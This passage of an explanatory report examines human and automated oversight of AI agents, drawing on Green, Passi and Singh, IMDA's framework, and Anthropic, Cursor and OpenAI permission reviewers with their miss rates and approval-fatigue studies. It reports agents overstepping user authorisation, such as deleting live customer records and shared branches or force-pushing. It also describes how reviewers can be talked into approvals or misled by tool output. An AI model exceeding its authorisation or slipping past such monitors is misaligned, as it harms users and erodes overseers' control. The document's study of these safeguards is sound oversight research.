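A court can rely on supervision in the same way. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and all the court's doubts about accuracy still apply if it can.

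Green would require agencies to justify a system before adopting it, by explaining in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and providing evidence that the proposed supervisors can do their job. The public would then review the case and could reject it. The mail-order company could do the equivalent by testing, before the agent touches the real database, whether an employee who reads deletion lists notices live customers on them.

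Most of the systems Green discusses make recommendations and leave an official to act on them. An AI agent may act many times before anyone looks, which makes supervision harder. However, Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. The critique therefore applies to approval prompts but not to limits that a principal sets in advance, such as a company withholding the delete function, because those limits don't rely on anyone's attention.

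### What a supervisor needs

When OpenAI launched an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were always in control. Passi and Singh start from this promise and identify four conditions that would have to be met for a user to be in control.

The user needs to know what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its settings change. They need to see and understand the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its output. They need control over what it does, such as the power to forbid an action or restrict its access to data. They also need to be able to intervene, for example by pausing or redirecting the agent, while that can still help. Intervention depends on the other three, because the user has to be able to tell when to pause the agent.

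In the products that Passi and Singh examined, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the agent, but paid less attention to giving users knowledge of the agent and ways to observe it. A confirmation prompt is easy to add, but a clear account of what an agent has done takes repeated design work with the people who will read it. The market also tends to reward agents that finish without interrupting anyone.

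Intervening without the other conditions can make matters worse. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. As Elish recounts, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so operators had to infer the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. The operators could override the safety system, but in Elish's account they had neither the information nor the authority to correct what had gone wrong.

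Even an expert with a good display can miss an error. One laboratory task in Passi and Singh's fieldwork was to label each frame of a fruit-fly video by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The agent sometimes moved data between Python, a programming language that counts from zero, and MATLAB, one that counts from one. If it didn't allow for the difference, every label was off by one frame. The code still ran without errors, and the plot looked plausible. Only someone who knew about the counting problem would think to look for it.

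This example shows why it matters who has to find such mistakes, though not how common they are, because Passi and Singh studied a small number of scientists and reported no error rates. If users have the duty, each biologist must know about the counting problem and remember to check for it. A builder or deployer could write one automatic test for all of them.

### What builders and deployers could do

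Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) further argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users carry nearly all the burden of oversight, and that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the abilities it requires. They cite evidence that people who rely on automated systems lose skill and vigilance. Users also have to pursue their own goals with the agent while checking whether each of its steps is safe.

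Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well. The builder counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version, which learns to write plans that are even easier to approve. This can happen unintentionally whenever a builder rewards approval as if it were always careful. They support this possibility with evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, but they do not demonstrate the loop in a working agent.

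They ask builders to add friction where it is most useful. A user might record their own view before seeing the agent's. At the mail-order company, an employee who had guessed about 500 duplicates would have had reason to question 1,140. The agent could also group related changes, so that the user reviews one complete set instead of answering dozens of separate prompts. Software could first check whatever doesn't need human judgement, such as whether any record on the list has a recent order. Before an important approval, the product might prompt the user to state what assumption the decision depends on.

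Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. The person who approves an agent's work should be competent to judge it and shouldn't gain from approving it. Deployers should also drop targets that reward people for approving as much as possible. If the mail-order company pays a manager a bonus for finishing the clean-up by Friday, someone else should read the deletion list.

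Better displays would not replace these measures. A clear explanation doesn't restore the attention of someone who has been reading explanations for six hours, and people can trust a system more because it explains itself, even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while several other steps are under way. They also don't expect better-aligned models to remove the need for supervision, partly because an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes get those needs wrong.

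This position paper draws many of its proposals from research on other kinds of automation, and its authors haven't tested the whole set on people who supervise AI agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike features that make them think harder. This gives builders a commercial reason to leave those features out, and a deployer can't easily add them to a product it bought.

### Singapore's division of the work

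Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, allocates these jobs in more detail. The framework is guidance, and most of its advice is about what organisations "should consider". It treats the organisation that deploys an agent as accountable for what the agent does.

Under IMDA's division of work, the mail-order company's leaders would have decided whether an agent should have access to the live customer table and how staff should escalate a problem. The product team would have tested the agent on a copy of the table, ideally one that included fathers and sons at the same address, and taught the employee how the agent tends to fail. The security team would have set the baseline protections and tried to break them. The employee would have had to attend the training, follow the company's rules and report anything odd.

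IMDA still wants people to approve some actions. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, such as edits to sensitive data, and for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and sent messages. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a checkpoint, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as a spending limit. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. People should be able to edit a complex plan as well as accept or refuse it, and a high-risk decision might require written reasons.

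An organisation should then check whether its supervisors are paying attention. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take. A low override rate or a very quick response may indicate rubber-stamping. In the mail-order case, response time is the easier signal to interpret. Reading 1,140 entries at one a second takes 19 minutes, so a supervisor who approves the list after ten seconds hasn't read it.

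A company can learn much less from the override rate when an agent rarely makes serious errors. Suppose, as before, that one clean-up in a thousand goes badly wrong. A careful supervisor who notices eight such errors in ten will reject one list in 1,250 on average, and a careless one who notices two in ten will reject one in 5,000. At twenty clean-ups a month, even the careful supervisor's first rejection would take more than five years on average.

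Mitchell and colleagues suggest a faster test: planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor finds. If the company slipped a live customer into twenty lists over a few months, the careful supervisor would catch about sixteen and the careless one about four. Someone would have to remove the planted records before the agent acted. The company could then estimate d, the chance that a check catches an error, and work out whether the check was worth its cost. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data to judge staff, and staff who know the company times their reviews may simply wait before clicking.

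IMDA also advises organisations to deny an action by default if the people who would approve it are unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new for which no approval policy exists. This would help with scheduled tasks that run while the user is offline, because an agent that needed approval to send an email would not send it without that approval. But the rule only covers actions that someone has marked for approval or that the system recognises as new.

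The framework still leaves some checking to users. IMDA wants organisations to tell people what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, but suggests that organisations might also ask users to double-check all the information the agent provides. Mitchell and colleagues object to this kind of instruction because users rarely have the means to carry it out.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC gave IMDA an example of how to divide the work. PwC Singapore uses three coordinated AI agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports, and gives four groups separate responsibilities. The last column shows how the same division would apply to the mail-order company.

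| Role at PwC | Responsibility | At the mail-order company |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirm that the use is appropriate, stay accountable for it and ensure that people oversee it | The head of customer service decides whether an agent should clean the live table |
| Technology risk team | Advise on controls, access rights and data sources | The database administrator recommends archiving instead of deletion |
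| AI Factory, the in-house development team | Build and monitor the system, set its guardrails and manage changes to the model | The engineers who set up the agent test it on a copy, and again after each model update |
| Users and subject specialists | Check, correct and approve each draft before anyone relies on it | The employee reviews the proposed merges |

PwC doesn't rely on users to notice that a model has changed, because they would have little chance of doing so. Users still have to check whether each draft is accurate and complete, but they are specialists in the subject and the firm treats the output as a first draft. This makes PwC's case easier than the mail-order company's, because a bad draft does no harm until someone relies on it, whereas a deletion takes effect at once. PwC divides these duties clearly, but it gives no figures for how many errors its reviewers catch, so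 the example doesn't show how well the division works.

### What only the user knows

The builder of the mail-order agent couldn't have known that the employee wanted the duplicates merged, however much it tested. If only the user knows what they want, it seems the user must do the checking after all.

Passi and Singh agree that users are necessary, but they object to making users responsible for systems that were not built for human oversight. Users can know what they want without being able to see whether they are getting it, and builders and deployers can help them see. They can also draw out what users know when it is useful.

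A user can't realistically put everything into the first instruction. The biologists in Passi and Singh's study argued about how much to include when they designed their tests. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the run cost more with the maximal one. The project's supervisor worried that the maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent to assemble an answer the scientists had already worked out. Other scientists wouldn't write such detailed prompts, and if they had to, there would be little point in delegating.

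The payments company Ant International, another of IMDA's case studies, is trying a different approach. An employee describes a goal in plain language, and the software proposes a step-by-step procedure that the employee can read and change. The software turns the procedure into code only after the employee confirms it. At the mail-order company, an employee who read the step "keep the newest record and delete the rest" could have explained that they wanted a merge. But they would still not have known about the father and son. To reveal them, the builder or deployer would have to make the software flag records with different dates of birth.

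The division is less clear for the family whose agent booked the wrong weekend. They have no employer to train them or give them a break, and the company that sells the agent can't fill that role, but it can let them require approval for anything nonrefundable. If they never change that setting, the agent follows the seller's default. It is fair to expect the family to know which weekend they meant, but the seller is responsible for whether the agent asks them before it buys nonrefundable tickets.

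### Many hands

When many people share a duty, all of them may neglect it. Elish uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's phrase for this, "the problem of many hands". Nissenbaum gave the example of the Therac-25, a machine that so many people had worked on, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to see what any one of them was responsible for. IMDA accepts that the number of parties involved in an AI agent can diffuse accountability in the same way. The mail-order company's engineers might assume that the builder had tested for shared addresses, while the builder assumed that its customers would test the agent on their own data.

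It is better to divide the duty into jobs, and give each to a named person with the power to do it, than to put the whole duty on one user. Making one user responsible would make it clear whom to call, but other people would still have shaped the system. On Flight 447, the rules clearly made the pilot in command responsible, but that did not get the sensors replaced. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records, order a new run or challenge a result before anyone uses it. They also want organisations to count this as part of the person's workload, since a duty added to a full day is likely to go undone.

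Gaps between companies are harder to close because no manager has authority over both sides. IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts. Passi and Singh add that a deployer should obtain the right to see incident records and commission an independent assessment before it adopts an agent, so that it doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill after an accident. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small mail-order company probably can't, and it may have one engineer to fill three of the four roles in PwC's scheme. If a deployer can't get the controls it needs, IMDA advises it to look for another product or narrow the agent's task. The mail-order company could let the agent list possible duplicates and have an employee merge them.

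## The view that software should check first and people handle exceptions

On this view, a second model checks each risky action before it runs, and people handle only the cases the software can't settle. A small company that can't spare anyone to read deletion lists could have software check them instead. The view borrows from the other two, since the principal still sets limits and the builder still designs the safeguards, but it drops the assumption that a person should approve routine actions.

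### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of its approval prompts, and in August it gave a figure of 97 percent. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the high rates don't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, yet the gap suggests that they think harder about what an agent intends to do than about one command in a long series. If so, it makes sense for people to review the plans while software checks the commands.

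Many users also configure their agents to skip permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the same habits among users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Without an automated reviewer, a tired person would check these users' agents, or nobody would.

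Anthropic's automated reviewer did much better than people in a trial with 1,053 paid testers. The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, because people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

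Software can also review actions while people sleep. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes to review. Before Anthropic released its reviewer, the engineer had begun building one that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

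### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. According to its documentation, by November 2026 new interactive terminal sessions started in this mode on every plan, including Enterprise.

Claude Code first applies any rules the user or their organisation has written. A deny rule blocks an action, an allow rule usually lets it run, and an ask rule shows a person a prompt. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside the broadest allow rules, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the reviewer.

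Next, Claude Code lets through actions that only read information, along with most edits to files in the project folder. Programmers can inspect and undo those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a file. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer model can make two passes. On the first, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that clears this pass runs at once. If the first pass flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions need only the first pass, so Anthropic pays for careful reasoning only when there is some sign of danger.

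Trębacz and colleagues explain why a separate model should review the agent's actions. Developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a refused permission as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and engineers can test and improve that decision separately.

### Deciding what the user authorised

The reviewer has to judge whether the user asked for an action, which is harder than judging whether the action is dangerous. In the "clean up old branches" case, the agent listed the branches on the shared server, then tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Under auto mode, the listing would run without review because it only reads information, but the deletion would go to the reviewer.

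The reviewer would receive the user's request, the deletion command and most of the agent's earlier actions. It would first check the command against its block rules, which cover destructive and irreversible actions. It would then look for an exception and find none. Finally, it would check whether the user had authorised this particular deletion. Anthropic says the reviewer would block the command because the request doesn't mention the server.

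Anthropic's configuration guide explains that a few blocks are absolute, such as the one on sending private data outside the organisation, but the user can lift the others by describing the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. For actions that match a block rule, this requirement is stricter than the law of agency, which lets an agent do whatever is necessary or incidental to its instructions.

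Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. A summary of the conversation can omit this restriction, so Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's own explanations, because the agent might talk it into approving something. In the original design, it also doesn't see what the agent's tools return, because a file or web page could contain text meant to mislead it. Anthropic tried including both, and the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

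At the mail-order company, a reviewer of this kind would have received the employee's sentence and a call to delete 1,140 records. A strict reviewer might have blocked the call, because "remove" doesn't clearly mean "delete permanently". The agent could then have archived the records, and someone could easily have restored the sixty customers. But the reviewer had no access to the records that the agent had read, so it would not have noticed the father and son and could not have checked whether the agent had picked the right customers.

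Claude Code also has the reviewer check a task before the main agent hands it to a sub-agent, while the reviewer can still compare the task with the user's request. In the sub-agent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look fully authorised.

### What happens after a refusal

The agent receives a reason for each refusal, which by November was usually just the name of the rule it had broken. In the March design, the agent was also told to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. For example, it might delete only the local branches or ask the user which branches to delete. The user gets a notification and can open a list of blocked actions and approve one for another try.

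After the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, and auto mode resumes once they approve an action. Users can't change these thresholds. Anthropic says repeated refusals usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the user's company. A person can supply that information, whereas another attempt by the agent probably won't help.

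When an agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. By November, Claude Code had stopped ending such runs at a threshold and instead blocked the action and let the agent continue with the rest of the task. This can save a night's work, but nobody handles the exception until morning, and by then the agent may have built several hours of work around a missing step. If the reviewer gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, much as IMDA recommends when the people who would approve it are unreachable.

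### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' Claude Code sessions. The reviewer's first pass flagged 8.5 percent of the actions. Its second pass cleared most of those, so the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent, or about 40 actions.

Even at this low rate, an agent that took 500 actions would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms came at random. A design that stopped for a person each time would interrupt most long runs for no reason. Here the refusal goes to the agent instead, so a false alarm usually leads to just one extra attempt. Three false alarms in a row would hardly ever happen by chance, so scattered false alarms should seldom reach the threshold for bringing in a person.

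Anthropic measured the miss rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer let through about nine of these actions, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to recognise too.

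The first pass alone missed only 6.6 percent, so more than half of the final misses were actions that it had correctly flagged and the second pass had released after further reasoning. That reasoning did, however, remove nearly all the false alarms.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the reviewer had recognised the danger but then treated something in the conversation as consent without checking whether it covered the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push. It could make the same mistake after an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

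Vague messages from the user can mislead the reviewer, but it needs the user's messages to recognise legitimate requests. Anthropic tested a version that saw only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products. They found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, and a far lower one when the requests stated what the agent could change. This supports Anthropic's explanation and means that automated review works best when the principal has set clear limits. An employee who types "archive duplicates, but only where the date of birth matches" gives the reviewer a much clearer limit to check against than one who types "remove the duplicate customer records".

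### Reviewers at Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, built a similar reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the company's account of the design by Gomes and McPeak, describes a reviewer that can open files in the project before it decides. This helps it judge a command to run a script, which may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. When the reviewer refuses a command, it explains why to the agent.

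Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. The 4 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4 percent, because Cursor's figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms and covers only actions that reached the reviewer.

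To test the reviewer, Cursor's engineers labelled 6,122 examples from about 12 hours of staff sessions and added invented cases of rare, serious mistakes. They ran cases repeatedly, because a reviewer that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions. But Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the reviewer allowed actions it should have blocked. Their figures show that it seldom interrupts people, which would also be true if it approved everything.

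OpenAI relies mostly on fixed limits. Its agent Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area with restricted access to files and the network, and needs approval only to go outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three, so the user faced three prompts instead of 720. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers requests but not the sandbox's limits.

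In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of overreaching actions and missed about one in ten. OpenAI made up these cases, whereas Anthropic's came from real sessions, so the two miss rates don't show which reviewer is better.

### Who does each job now

An automated reviewer takes over part of the work of recovery. In auto mode, the six jobs fall to the following people and programs.

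| Job | Who does it in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Notice | The reviewer, before an action runs; the user, the deployer or the people harmed, if the reviewer misses it |
| Stop | The reviewer and any preset rules; the user, after repeated refusals |
| Diagnose | The agent, from the name of the rule it broke; the user, from the list of blocked actions |
| Restore | The user or the deployer |
| Tell those affected | The deployer |
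| Prevent a repeat | The user or an administrator, by changing the rules; Anthropic, by improving the reviewer and its default rules |

The reviewer acts mostly before any damage occurs. If it had approved the mail-order agent's deletion, the company would still have had to find the sixty customers, restore their records and write to them. The company might also have started this work later, because nobody had been watching the run.

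To prevent a repeat, an administrator has to judge why the reviewer made the mistake. If it keeps blocking a server that the company owns, the administrator can add the server to a list of trusted systems. If it approves something it should have blocked, the administrator can write a new rule. But most of the misses in Anthropic's tests arose from how the reviewer interpreted consent, and the customer can only work around that weakness because Anthropic controls the fixed instructions on consent.

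Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) nevertheless make individual customers responsible for all actions that Claude takes for them, including mistakes that the checks miss. The terms offer the service "as is" and, as far as the law allows, limit Anthropic's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid over the previous six months. Companies that use Claude through business accounts have separate terms.

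Under these terms, users also should not rely on Claude's actions without independently confirming their accuracy. That fits poorly with a feature meant to spare people from checking each action, because users who follow the terms lose much of the benefit. Users who don't follow them bear the loss when the reviewer misjudges a request. Elish's moral crumple zone applies here too, especially now that auto mode is the default and many users never chose it.

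### Work that still needs a person

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It might be a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves when it made auto mode the default. The mail-order company's live customer table is a production system, so by this standard a person should have reviewed the deletion first.

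The earlier calculation for the mail-order company helps show why the stakes matter. Without any other check, a supervisor who reads the deletion list saves the company an average of $36 per clean-up and costs $10. Suppose an automated reviewer first catches 83 percent of serious errors, as in Anthropic's test, and the supervisor is as good as before at noticing the rest. The supervisor's check is then worth only 17 percent of $36, or about $6, so the company should drop it. But if a serious error would cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the check is worth about $61 and the company should keep it.

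The reviewer might do much worse at this company than in Anthropic's test, because it can't recognise errors like the confusion of father and son. In that case, the supervisor would also be worth keeping when the stakes are lower.

Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already divide their work this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. The engineer says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer who runs agents overnight still reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

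A company can set up the same division with an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. The mail-order company could apply one to the permanent delete function and let the reviewer handle everything else. The employee would then see a few prompts a month instead of dozens a day, and might read them. But someone has to recognise in advance which actions are high-stakes. The mail-order agent mistook the live customer table for a marketing list, and an employee who made the same mistake would have seen no reason to write the rule.

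## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

The calculation for the mail-order company assumed that a supervisor who reads the deletion list notices a serious error eight times in ten. That figure was a guess, and the argument over who should oversee agents depends a good deal on the real rate. In 2026, several research teams measured how often people refuse harmful actions and found rates from about one in twenty to about three in four. Much of the difference seems to come from how many requests people had already answered, how many of those requests were harmful, and what the screen told them.

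### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic published the largest of these studies in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

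Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
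| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that had both the software and a person check commands would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than with the software alone.

In this trial, testers were worse at catching the commands that the software reviewer missed than the ones it caught. They refused about 15 percent of the commands it blocked and about 5 percent of those it let through. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their successes had been unrelated to the reviewer's.

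The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, although tiredness may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

The comparison between people and software is fair in one important way, because both judged the same commands. The 13.6 percent figure is much less likely to hold elsewhere. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and they worked in an environment built for the study, where they might reasonably have assumed that nothing could break. An engineer who sees a command that would delete their company's database has more reason to read it and knows more about what the database is for. But people who know they are being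 evaluated may take more care than usual, and many real mistakes are less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in this comparison. Its reviewer missed 11 percent of the planted commands but 17 percent of the real cases of overreach in the March tests, so the planted commands may have been easier for it to catch.

None of this makes a bare approval prompt reliable, because even owners three times as careful as these testers would approve more than half of the dangerous commands they see.

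### Approvals in daily use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests in their own work. That rate can't confirm the trial's result, because nobody knows how many of those requests were harmful.

Users' settings show more about how closely they supervise agents. Anthropic found that 5 percent of active users of the command-line version had set rules that allow any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules that allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost whatever a shell command can. Some 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Users with these settings nominally supervise the agent, but they let it take many important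 actions without asking them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Telling users to pay attention would only partly solve the problem of users letting agents act without asking, and it wouldn't help when the prompt leaves out the command's effect. These reports can't show how often review works, because people don't report the deletions they prevent.

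According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, which both sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their replies to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in its reply that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. The document also cites Google DeepMind work on attackers who might deliberately wear reviewers down or feed them harmless-looking summaries.

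Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions appears to provide the missing evidence on harm. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. Harm counted as serious if it rated at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database, as the mail-order agent did.

But nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automated sessions each include six harmful ones, and that the safety systems flag 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automated ones, including all the harmful ones. The shares would then be 6 percent and 2.4 percent, even though harmful sessions were equally common in both modes.

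### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from beginners, requiring approvals less often but interrupting more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

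Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each action beforehand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still finished without one.

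People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Others already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The study doesn't count mistakes that passed without an interruption, so it can't show whether the experienced users' method catches more than the beginners' does. It also compares newer users with more experienced ones, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been bolder from the start.

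Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give their agents more freedom.

### Errors that look like success

A command to wipe a disk looks alarming, but the mail-order agent's deletion looked like the job the employee had asked for. Finding out whether people catch that kind of error requires a different test.

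Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed on an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, their confidence in their work was 4 or 5 out of 5.

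In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the code would have returned the full charge instead of zero.

The researchers followed each case step by step to see where people went wrong. Laziness explains little, since participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 of those, the checking stayed general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In another five, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. They produced evidence of the real defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The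 most common difficulty was therefore knowing what to test, which people can't learn from a warning to be careful.

Programming skill helped. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that users become good supervisors through practice alone.

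A visible failure also made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had failed its checks in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study. If it holds, it suggests that a single success is enough to make people relax, and a good agent succeeds far more than once between failures.

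*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people similarly missed mistakes made by an agent that browses the web. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but trusted it anyway.

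This is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps can reassure people even when one of them contains the error.

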